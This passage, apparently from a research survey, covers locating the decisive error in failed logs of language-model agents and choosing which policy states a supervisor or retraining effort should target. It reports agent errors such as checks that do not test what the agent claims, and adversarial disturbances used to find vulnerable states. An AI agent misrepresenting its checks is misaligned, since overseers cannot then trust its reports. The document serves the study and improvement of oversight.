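| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

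Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent and worst for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps, but no single procedure achieved both. The first figure is the average for reading the whole log, and the second for going step by step. The differences on the Magentic-One logs amount to only a few logs, since 3.5% is two logs and 8.8% is five.

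Both of the other procedures become less reliable as the log gets longer. A step-by-step search ends too early if the model flags a good step by mistake. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of good steps and the decisive step came after 15 others, the search would reach it only 46% of the time. In a binary search, one wrong answer discards the half that contains the decisive step. A log of 64 steps takes six answers, and if each were right 80% of the time, all six would be right only 26% of the time. An engineer who replays a run gets each answer from a test, but with only the record, each answer is the model's judgment.

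Combining two of the procedures raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.9% to 12.3%. The model first named an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures. This could help an engineer choose which agent to improve, even if many individual answers are wrong.

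### Chance, tolerance and long logs

A random guess finds the right step in a log of T steps with probability 1/T, which is 10% for 10 steps, 2% for 50 and 0.8% for 130. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts chance at 12.1% for the short logs instead of 19.1%, which better fits their average length of 8.7 steps. By the lower figure, all three procedures in the first results did slightly better than chance, whereas by the higher one they did worse.

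Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that an even simpler rule, always choosing the longest step, was right in about 19% of the short logs and 20% of the Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o was right in at most 14% of the Magentic-One logs, whichever of the three procedures it used.

Some studies also accept answers close to the labelled step, which makes a guess much more likely to count as correct. If an answer can be off by up to three steps, a guess in the middle of a ten-step log covers seven of the ten steps. On the Magentic-One logs, a tolerance of five steps raised the accuracy of reading the whole log to 43%. But half of these logs have 32 steps or fewer, and a random guess would succeed about a third of the time in a log of 32 steps.

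Accuracy falls as logs get longer. When Zhang and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, all three procedures scored close to 0% in the group with 93 to 130 steps. Each group has only about a dozen logs, but a larger comparison in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend. The accuracy of its baseline methods fell from 35–50% on short logs to below 15% on long ones. Random guessing also gets less accurate as logs get longer, so an accuracy of 15% on logs of 100 steps is 15 times chance, whereas GPT-4o's 13.5% on the short logs is hardly better than guessing.

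Newer models do considerably better than older ones. Qi and colleagues gave seven recent models whole logs from Who&When. Claude Opus 4.6 found the labelled step in 47% of the short logs and 28% of the Magentic-One logs, while GPT-5.4 found it in 29% and 14%.

### Why the decisive step can look reasonable

In one Magentic-One run, the agents had to find what three carriers charge to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8, the web-browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, opened a FedEx price calculator and returned an empty form. The planning agent recorded FedEx as done, and every later step relied on that false record. Opening a price calculator doesn't look like a serious mistake, and nothing in the log makes the step stand out.

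In another run, an agent wrote code that assumed a web search had returned a list of results. The search had returned nothing, so the code crashed at the next step. The error message is much easier to notice than the faulty assumption. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who describe both cases, call this problem "downstream contamination". Once a run has gone wrong, later steps can look worse than the step that caused the trouble.

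Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify the cause. The Who&When logs include what each agent produced but not the exact text it received. An agent that ignored an instruction may therefore look the same as one that never received it because another program had cut it from the context. TraceElephant, a newer dataset, also records each step's input.

A mistake can also be obvious without affecting the outcome. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs, and the annotators found 381 in 1,373 steps. Only one step in each run was labelled critical, which leaves 331 other errors. The agents later repaired 62% of these. Another 7% were never repaired but had no effect, as when an agent miscounted four search results as two and no later decision depended on the number. The remaining 31% persisted until the end of the run.

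Even a perfect error detector would not be enough to identify the critical step. With nearly eight errors per run, picking one of the detected errors at random would find it only about one time in eight.

### Following each error to the end of the run

TRAJDEBUG, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, traces what happens to each error. A language model carries out the following steps:

1. Summarise the log at three levels of detail, so that the model can read nearby steps in full and distant ones in brief.
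2. Look for errors in each step. The model has to quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction, earlier result or other text that it contradicts.
3. Group errors that contradict the same thing, since one false belief may appear in several steps.
4. Check whether the agent later corrected the error and whether it left a lasting effect.
5. Discard errors that had no lasting effect, then choose the one that best explains the failure.

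An error can have a lasting effect even if the agent repairs it. If the repair takes more than half of the run, TRAJDEBUG keeps the error as a candidate, because the agent may have run out of steps as a result.

The researchers tested the method on seven datasets, including 486 newly labelled runs of customer-service agents on τ²-Bench and programming agents on SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step. TRAJDEBUG uses the language model Qwen3-235B, so comparing it with the same model reading the whole log shows what the procedure adds.

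| Dataset | Average steps | Qwen3 reading the whole log | Best of seven models reading the whole log | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 9 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 52 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 29 | 42.8 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 24.4 |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| GAIA | 29 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 38.8 |
| WebShop | 52 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 |

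The procedure improved Qwen3's accuracy on every dataset, but its lead over the best directly prompted model is less certain. It led by one run in 400 on τ²-Bench and by six in 86 on SWE-Bench Pro, and on two datasets another model did better just by reading the log.

Removing the check on whether errors had a lasting effect lowered accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro from 24.4% to 16.3%, slightly below Qwen3 reading the whole log. This supports the idea that a long list of errors is of little use unless you know which ones mattered. Summarizing long histories was even more important. Cutting them off instead lowered accuracy to 15.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 52.8% to 20.0% on τ²-Bench.

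### Tracing consequences back to their cause

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues take a different approach in SOAP, which uses the internal activations of a language model instead of its written judgments. The model reads the log, and SOAP averages its activations over the text of each step to get a vector v. It collects the same kind of vectors from other failed runs and calculates the main directions along which they lie. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary steps. The first score is high for a step that has only a small component along a selected range of them:

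S = 1 / (average squared component of v along the selected directions)

This score alone often picks out a consequence of the mistake. SOAP therefore also measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while reading a later one, and uses this as an estimate of which steps depend on which. Each step's final score is

S̃ = S + γB

where B is the average score of the later steps that depend on it, weighted by attention, and γ sets how much those later steps count.

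Suppose a run has three steps, with scores of 1 for a harmless search, 4 for faulty code and 5 for the crash. Each step depends only on the one before it, and γ is 0.6. The final scores are then 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 for the search, 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 for the code and 5 for the crash. The highest score has moved from the crash to the code.

This adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When logs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One logs, a gain of less than one log in a test set of 29.

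Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues present SOAP as needing no step labels for training. The directions need none, but they used labels from 20% of the logs to choose other settings, including γ and the range of directions. With random directions and the same kind of tuning, the method still reached 33.3% accuracy on the short logs. So the failed runs contribute useful information, but much of the accuracy doesn't come from them.

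SOAP can also give an engineer a shortlist. The labelled step was among its top three in 75% of the short logs and among its top five in 51% of the Magentic-One logs. Reading five steps instead of fifty saves a lot of work, but the right step will be missing about half the time.

### Learning from successful runs

Failed runs need labels before they can show a model which step was wrong, whereas successful runs are easy to collect. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network called OAT on 100 successful runs. The network learns how a language model's internal representation of a run normally changes from step to step. In a failed run, OAT scores each step by the squared distance between the actual representation and the one the network predicts:

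eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

OAT then returns a set of suspicious steps. Yeh and colleagues report that its F1 score was 20% higher than that of prompted language models on runs similar to its training data, and 7% higher on other runs. It was also 200 to 5,000 times faster.

Like other measures of unfamiliarity, this score can be high for a step that was right. It may also be low for a mistake that the agent failed to repair, if agents often make the same mistake in successful runs and then repair it.

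Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested OAT, SOAP and several other methods on the same halves of Who&When. ErrorProbe and CHIEF use a language model to analyse a log in several stages, and CHIEF also builds a graph of causes. StepFinder is a classifier trained on failed runs with step labels. The table gives exact-step accuracy in percent when the methods are not given the correct answer to the question.

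| Method | Short logs | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Longest step | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5, whole log at once | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5, binary search | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5, CHIEF | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5, ErrorProbe | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| OAT | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| StepFinder | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |

SOAP did best on the Magentic-One logs and about as well as ErrorProbe on the short logs. It beat CHIEF on the Magentic-One logs by fewer than three logs out of 29, and SOAP's designers ran the comparison. On CORRECT-Error, a much larger dataset of 2,226 mostly short logs, SOAP scored 61.8%, compared with 59.9% for the best prompted method using the same language model.

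The test was also hard for OAT. The researchers had trained it on runs from a different source, and it had to name a single step, although its designers meant it to return a set of steps.

### Explicit rules, trained classifiers and panels of judges

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which checks a log against explicit rules. AgentScope first converts the log into a graph that records each step's purpose, reasoning and action, and how the steps depend on one another. It then checks for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating steps without reason, stopping too soon or overlooking earlier information. For one of these rules, a language model judges whether a step's stated purpose matches the command that follows. Finally, AgentScope chooses the violation that best explains the failed outcome.

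With GPT-4o, AgentScope found the exact labelled step in 28.6% of the short Who&When logs, compared with 16.7% for reading the whole log and 15.1% for going through it step by step. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope and the step-by-step procedure both scored 25.4% on the short logs, and the step-by-step procedure scored higher on the Magentic-One logs (24.1% against 22.4%). Bi and colleagues also report accuracies of up to 77.8%, but only when any answer within three steps of the labelled one counts as correct, on logs that have at most ten steps.

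AgentScope did much better on AgentErrata, a dataset its designers built by inserting faults into 303 successful runs. With GPT-4o, it found 30.0% of the faults, while the step-by-step method found 8.9%. Part of this advantage comes from the dataset's design, because the inserted faults belong to the same ten kinds that AgentScope looks for.

With enough labelled failures, an engineer can train a classifier on them. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) do this in *ASCon*, with a model that combines the text of each step with information from the steps before and after it. The model uses separate weights for the two directions, because earlier steps help show whether an action was right and later ones show what it led to. It also builds a profile of each agent from all its steps and uses that profile when it classifies each step.

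On failed runs labelled with a single root fault, ASCon identified the right step 63.3% of the time and the right agent 81.0% of the time. StepFinder, the best of the other methods on the same runs, scored 52.7% and 75.2%. ASCon was better at finding the step on programming and general agent tasks, but the two methods tied on mathematics. StepFinder scored much lower on Who&When, so a trained classifier may not work well on unfamiliar logs, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

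In AgentLocate, a method by Xia and colleagues, one language model proposes an agent and a step. Several evaluator models with different instructions then examine the proposal and give their own answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The method adds up the confidences for each answer. If one evaluator chooses step 8 with confidence 0.9, and two choose step 5 with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, step 5 wins by 1.1 to 0.9. The researchers then fine-tune the proposing model on the evaluators' answers and explanations, and use it alone to judge new logs.

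They report that AgentLocate finds both the agent and the step more accurately than earlier methods on Who&When and a second dataset, Aegis-Bench. They also report that the panel's vote is a poor final answer, even though it is part of the improved judge's training data. None of the models tests its answer by running the correction.

### What the step labels measure

All these accuracies measure agreement with labels, and the labels depend on how the annotators interpreted "decisive". Zhang and colleagues formally define correcting a step to include adjusting every later action "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in any solvable task, because a team that corrects it and then does everything right will succeed. Even a typing error that the agent fixes one step later would count as decisive. But when an engineer replays a run, the policy chooses the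 later actions itself and may fail again for another reason.

The annotators applied the definition less literally, since they also had to judge which mistakes were serious enough to cause the failure. But Bi and colleagues observe that the Who&When labels generally mark the first mistake. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain of events, such as when the team submitted its wrong answer. Some of its choices were therefore counted as errors because it was looking for a different step from the one the labels mark.

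Annotators can apply a definition consistently if the runs are easy enough to follow. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi and colleagues had three people independently label each new run. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for the customer-service runs and 0.67 for the much longer programming runs. In about 8% of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step. The best automatic method found the labelled step in only 24% of the programming runs, so disagreement among people explains only part of its low accuracy.

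High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, however. Three people can all believe that a different search would have saved the run, when the agent would have misread those results too.

Yeh and colleagues label every step that was wrong given what came before it, was never corrected and contributed to the failure. They do not rely on an imagined correction because, they point out, annotators can neither obtain a perfect replacement action nor rerun the task from it, and several errors often combine to cause a failure.

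Scores for the two kinds of label aren't comparable. Suppose steps 5, 15 and 25 all contributed to a failure. A method that names only step 15 is wrong if the label is step 5. If the label is the whole set, the same answer has perfect precision but includes only one of the three steps, which gives an F1 score of 0.5.

Inserting faults into successful runs, as in AgentErrata, gives more certain labels, because the researchers know which step they changed. But agents may not make the same mistakes on their own. An engineer who can rebuild even a few of the original runs can test the labels by replaying those runs with the labelled step corrected.

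## How to choose which states to repair or supervise, and check the choice

Engineers rarely have time to correct every error or watch every step, so they have to rank the policy's states and start at the top. The best ranking depends on their goal.

### Match the score to the purpose

Criticality is the right score for choosing which states to protect against disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a faulty motor or someone tampering with the policy's commands. The policy's error rate hardly matters, because a disturbance changes the action whatever the policy chose. The delivery robot almost never errs at the stair edge, but a shove there could end the run, so it makes sense to put a railing there.

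For collecting corrections from an expert, the probability of an error matters more, because the policy learns little from states where it already acts correctly. An expert would have to check about 1,000 decisions at the stair edge to find one error, but only about five at the narrow door. In the corridor, three or four would be enough, but those corrections would barely help. The tolerance therefore has to be high enough to exclude harmless errors.

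For raising the success rate, the performance difference lemma gives a state's score as visits × probability of an error × the drop in the chance of success that an error causes. The score should include visits when choosing states for retraining, but not for supervision. Retraining the robot to handle the door takes about the same work however often it meets a door, so the same work gains more in states the robot visits often. A supervisor spends time on every visit, so the gain per check is only the probability of an error times the drop it causes.

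Suppose a supervisor can check one of the robot's 23 decisions in each run, and always corrects an error there.

| How the supervisor chooses | Decision checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | None | 0.9155 |
| Highest probability of an error | One in the corridor | 0.9156 |
| Highest criticality | Stair edge | 0.9163 |
| At random | Any of the 23 | 0.9192 |
| Highest probability × cost | Narrow door | 0.9951 |

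Choosing states at random does better here than choosing them by error probability or by criticality, because random choice selects the door once in 23 runs.

The example was built to make the scores disagree, and they will agree more often in tasks where the critical states are also the difficult ones. Computing the product also requires two estimates instead of one. If the estimated probability of an error is ten times too high, the product will be ten times too high as well.

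### Advice at important states and advice on mistakes

Torrey and Taylor compared several of these choices at equal advice budgets. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. It could advise in the first 1,000 states (early advising), in states above a threshold of importance (importance advising), or only on the mistakes a student announced in those states (mistake correcting). It could also use a classifier to predict the student's mistakes (predictive advising).

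Torrey and Taylor measured how quickly the students learned, averaging at least 30 trials for each strategy. Importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was consistently better than importance advising. In one pairing, the same advice budget lasted 20 games with importance advising and 100 with mistake correcting. Early advising was no better than no advice in that pairing.

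The thresholds that worked best were above zero, so importance helped too. But the researchers tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best. This gives importance advising an advantage over early advising, which has no threshold to tune. The comparison between importance advising and mistake correcting is fairer because both have a threshold.

*Learning to Teach* (2017) objects that students can't always announce their actions. For example, a person who gets hints from a system while playing a game can't be expected to declare each move in advance. Predictive advising avoids this problem but depends on an accurate classifier. When teacher and student shared the same features in Pac-Man, the classifier was right 79–86% of the time and predictive advising beat importance advising. In a pairing where the classifier was right only 61% of the time, predictive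 advising did slightly worse. An engineer with a finished policy seldom has this problem, because they can compute the policy's next action before executing it.

### Weighting training by criticality

Ciftci and colleagues use criticality to decide which parts of a robot's training data matter most. Their score, SCRIM (short for State CRIticality Measure), is the worst effect that a small, bounded error in the action could have. They calculate it in four steps:

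1. Train a policy to imitate demonstrations, then freeze it.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to add a small disturbance to each of the policy's actions. It receives −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns to cause failures.
3. Train a critic alongside it to estimate Q̄(s, a), the adversary's expected return after the robot takes action a in state s. A higher value means that failure is more likely.
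4. Score each state in the demonstrations by how much the disturbance raises this value.

The score is

C(s) = Q̄(s, a_E + δ(s)) − Q̄(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action and δ(s) is the adversary's disturbance. If the chance of success is 0.9 after the expert's action and 0.5 after the disturbed one, the two values are −0.5 and −0.9 (ignoring discounting), and the score is 0.4. The critic learns from runs in which the adversary keeps interfering, so its estimates of success are lower than the undisturbed policy's.

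The researchers also have to choose how large a disturbance to allow. The limit has to be large enough that some states look critical, but small enough that not every state does. In a simulated cube-stacking task, random disturbances at every step lowered the success rate from 72% to 64% with a limit of 0.001, to 24% with 0.005 and to zero with 0.02. Ciftci and colleagues used 0.005 for this task.

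Two measures, the best action value minus the average and the variance of the action values, compare all possible actions, including many that a trained robot would never take. When a robot had to pick up a hammer, these measures peaked while objects were in contact. But SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, when a slight misalignment could make the hammer fall.

The researchers then trained new policies that gave more weight to states with high scores. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the weightings so that all were about equally concentrated on their highest-weighted states. The table shows success rates in percent over 100 runs.

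| Weighting | Stack cubes | Turn a tap | Insert a peg | Use a hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Variance of action values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus average | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

The gains over uniform training in stacking and hammering are roughly four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 8-point gain in turning a tap is barely larger than its standard error of 7. The results also depend on the disturbance limit. With four other limits, SCRIM scored 73–83% in stacking, still better than uniform training, and 37–42% in turning a tap, about the same as uniform training.

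SCRIM can also select which data to keep. Policies trained on a quarter of the demonstration states had an average success rate of 54.0% when SCRIM selected the states and 47.0% when the selection was random. Uniform training on all the data averaged 48.5%, which is lower than training on SCRIM's quarter. Peg insertion was again an exception, with a success rate of 13% on SCRIM's quarter and 26% on the full data.

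Two trials used a real robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a large pretrained policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. Training the adversary took 50 runs for stacking a cube and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With SCRIM weighting, the success rate rose from 56% to 76% in stacking and from 56% to 88% in hanging the tape. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs. The improvement with the tape is 2.7 times its standard error, but the improvement in stacking is only five extra successes and could easily be chance.

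### Why the weighting did not help with the peg

Ciftci and colleagues found that weighting helped when the uniformly trained policy made larger errors in critical states than elsewhere. In cube stacking, that policy's actions tended to be further from the expert's in more critical states, and weighting flattened this trend. In peg insertion, the policy was already comparatively accurate in critical states, and weighting barely changed its success rate.

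Their theoretical argument helps to explain this. Starting from the performance difference lemma, they prove that

return lost ≤ constant × average of [C(s) × ‖π(s) − a_E‖²] + small terms

where the average is over the states the expert visits, and ‖π(s) − a_E‖ is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The bound therefore combines how often a state occurs, how much harm an error does there and how large the policy's error is. Imitation training often already minimises the squared distance, so adding a weight for criticality makes it minimise something close to the whole product. If the distances are already small in the critical states, the weighting has little left to reduce.

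The proof assumes that the return changes smoothly with the action and that the expert's action is the best one nearby. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for a gripper that either catches a handle or misses it. The bound applies to an exact version of the score, not to a trained critic's estimate, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The pattern rests on four tasks, only one of which clearly failed to improve, so it's a plausible explanation more than an established rule. The peg policy still fails three times out of four. Its errors in critical states may be small compared with its other errors but too large for the peg to enter the hole, or the demonstrations may not show how to recover from a bad approach. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can't add a recovery that the demonstrations don't contain.

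A separate experiment tested whether high scores mark vulnerable steps by disturbing the policy only at the highest-scoring 5% to 30% of steps, depending on the task. The adversary's disturbances at these steps lowered the success rate by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 6 points at the same share of steps chosen at random. But random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps lowered it by only 0 to 3 points.

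SCRIM therefore finds states where an error in a particular direction would be disastrous, but a policy's ordinary errors may seldom go in that direction. In cube stacking, random noise at every step cut the success rate from 72% to 24%, while noise at only the top 5% of steps lowered it by one percentage point. Most of the harm from ordinary noise must come from the other steps or build up over many steps. SCRIM is thus better suited to protecting against the worst case than to predicting which of a policy's typical errors will cause failures.

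### Restarting training just before an error

A different approach starts from errors the policy has actually made. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, train a terminal agent, a language model that completes tasks by running commands on a computer. They first compile a profile of its errors:

1. The agent proposes its next command.
2. A stronger model reads the record so far and flags the command if it makes failure more likely.
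3. If the command is flagged, the stronger model writes a replacement, which has to pass the same check.
4. The accepted command runs, and the agent continues from there.

Correcting each error lets the run continue, which reveals later errors but also changes which states the agent visits. An agent that normally gets stuck at step 5 will reach step 30 with these corrections and make errors there that it would seldom make alone. The profile therefore describes a partly repaired policy, which is useful for planning later repairs but may overstate how often the current policy makes those later errors.

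The profile covered 2,017 tasks and found 12,746 error steps, which another model grouped by cause. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of the errors, and at least one of them occurred in 75.4% of the tasks. Most of the other errors depended on details of a single task, such as an unusual log format, so fixing them would be unlikely to help with other tasks.

The most common type, with 15.4% of the errors, was a check that doesn't test what the agent claims. In one example, the agent said it was testing what a program does with a score of 1, but the input it chose produced a score of 7. The second most common type, with 11.5%, was repeating a check whose answer was already known. The stronger model had instructions not to penalise slowness, but many of these repetitions probably did nothing worse than waste time. The profile measures how often an error occurs, not how much it affects the outcome,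 so some common errors may be harmless, like the robot's in the corridor.

Tian and colleagues then selected 80 examples of each type and restarted training runs at the step just before the error. To restore that point, they reran all the earlier commands in a fresh environment and kept the example only if every output matched. This left 219 of the 640 examples, from 189 tasks. The agent earned a reward only if both the finished work passed the task's tests and a judge found that the agent's first five steps had avoided the error.

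The agent was a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers compared their method with TMax, an existing training recipe that starts each run at the beginning of the task and rewards only the final result. They tested the models on Terminal-Bench Lite (100 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The table gives average scores in percent as each part of the method is added.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
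|---|---|---|
| TMax on 189 random tasks | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| TMax on the 189 tasks with the common errors | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Same tasks, starting just before an error | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| Same, with a reward for avoiding the error (MiRL) | 51.8 | 21.3 |
| TMax-4B, trained on tasks from a pool of 14,600 | 47.4 | 20.6 |

Choosing tasks where the agent errs made training worse when runs started from the beginning of the task. These tasks were harder, and the share of task groups in which every attempt failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. The agent learns nothing from those groups. Restarting just before the error then raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 7.9 points, and adding an extra reward raised it by another 6.5.

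However, restarting without the extra reward beat ordinary training on random tasks by only 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 0.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These comparisons don't include restarting at random steps of the same runs. Starting partway through a task makes it shorter and easier to finish, so some of the 7.9 points may come from that rather than from targeting errors.

The researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the less biased test. In 16 further evaluations on that test, MiRL averaged 21.1% and TMax-4B 20.2%, a difference about as large as its standard error. The two are roughly equal, but MiRL used only 35% as many training rollouts, including those for the profile. The researchers trained each recipe only once, on one base model, so another training run might change the ranking.

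### How many losses a criticality score can catch

Supervisors need a score they can compute while the policy is running. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* offers an easily interpreted one, the safety margin, which is the number of random actions in a row that the policy could take without losing more than a stated amount of reward. The paper develops a method first outlined in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

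The method begins with what the paper calls true criticality, the expected return lost by replacing the policy's next n actions with random ones. Estimating this takes many simulated runs from the same state, which is too slow for live use, so the method uses a quick substitute, the gap between the highest and lowest action values or log-probabilities. It calculates both measures for 1,000 states to find how large the true loss can be at each level of the substitute, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The safety margin is the largest n for which this loss stays within the tolerance.

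They tested it on Beamrider, a video game in which the player's ship can be destroyed. For one policy, the margin averaged 3.1 actions over whole games but 0.5 at the last step before the ship was destroyed. The quick score at that last step was in its top 5% in 47 of 100 games. For a policy trained by another method, the figure was 22%. A random 5% of steps would include the last one in about 5% of games, so both results are much better than chance.

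*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the first policy's errors. This is untested, because nobody intervened. The measurement covers the last step before each loss, when the ship may already have been past saving. If so, a supervisor would need to act earlier.

The true criticality is also low just before a loss that the policy's own action causes, because a random action would do no worse. The quick score can still be high there, since the policy may have learned that the choice matters in similar situations where it acts correctly. The score is then useful for finding these losses because it estimates the true criticality wrongly. It would be low if the policy had never learned that such situations matter, as with the car that drives through red lights.

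### When most alarms are false

As with alarms for failed runs, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false when errors are rare. Suppose a policy errs in 1% of its steps, and a detector flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct actions. In 10,000 steps, there are 100 errors and 9,900 correct actions. The detector flags 90 of the errors, but also 495 of the correct actions. The share of its alarms that are right is

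90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

If the policy erred in only 0.1% of its steps, as the robot does at the stair edge, under 2% of the alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms in the first example to nearly half.

Checks that find an error only 15% of the time can still be useful. If each check takes a minute, the supervisor finds an error every 6.5 minutes on average, compared with every 100 minutes when checking steps at random. A check is worthwhile if the probability of an error, times the value of correcting it, exceeds the value of the time spent checking.

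False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. Suppose another model replaces every flagged action, and its replacement is wrong 20% of the time. The model would leave 18 of the 90 detected errors uncorrected and turn 99 of the 495 correct actions into errors. With the 10 errors the detector missed, the total would be 127, more than the 100 the policy made alone. Such a system should compare the policy's action with the replacement before switching, or switch only when the alarm is very likely to be right.

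### Test the choice by correcting the policy

The most direct way to check a ranking is to correct the policy's actions in the states it puts first and see how much the results improve:

1. Set aside starting conditions that played no part in calculating the scores or choosing a threshold.
2. Fix a budget, such as one corrected decision per run.
3. Run the policy from these conditions, and let the reference policy or an expert choose the action in the flagged states. Leave the policy in control everywhere else.
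4. Repeat this with the same number of decisions chosen at random, and again with the same number chosen by criticality.
5. Compare the success rates with one another and with the uncorrected policy's.

Fresh runs matter because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and an equal budget matters because almost any method looks good if it can correct enough decisions. Comparing with random choices shows whether the ranking helps, and comparing with criticality shows whether estimating the policy's errors adds anything. The same test could be applied to BET's error-prone states, which Liu and colleagues never compared with a policy's actual errors.

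In the robot example, 100 runs of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish corrections at the door (success rate 0.995) from random ones (0.919), since the difference is 2.7 times its standard error. Perfect action at the stair edge raises the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so detecting this effect would take roughly 900,000 runs with the corrections and as many without.

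For rare but serious errors, an engineer with a simulator can estimate frequency and severity separately. They can force a wrong action at the stairs a few dozen times to measure how much it lowers the return, then record many ordinary visits to estimate how often the policy chooses it. They can then multiply the two estimates to get the expected gain without waiting for the robot to fall on its own.

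The test also detects corrections that are right for an expert but wrong for this policy, such as sending the slipping walker along the edge of the cliff. A method that measured only disagreement with the expert would count that correction as an improvement.

After retraining, the engineer should repeat the test and check whether errors that the training didn't target have changed. Tian and colleagues measured four types of error from new starting points. With MiRL, the share of attempts containing a misleading test fell from 26.7% to 8.1% when scored by the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% when scored by a different one. TMax-4B scored much higher on the benchmarks than the untrained model, but it printed binary files as text in 21.9% of attempts, up from 4.1%.
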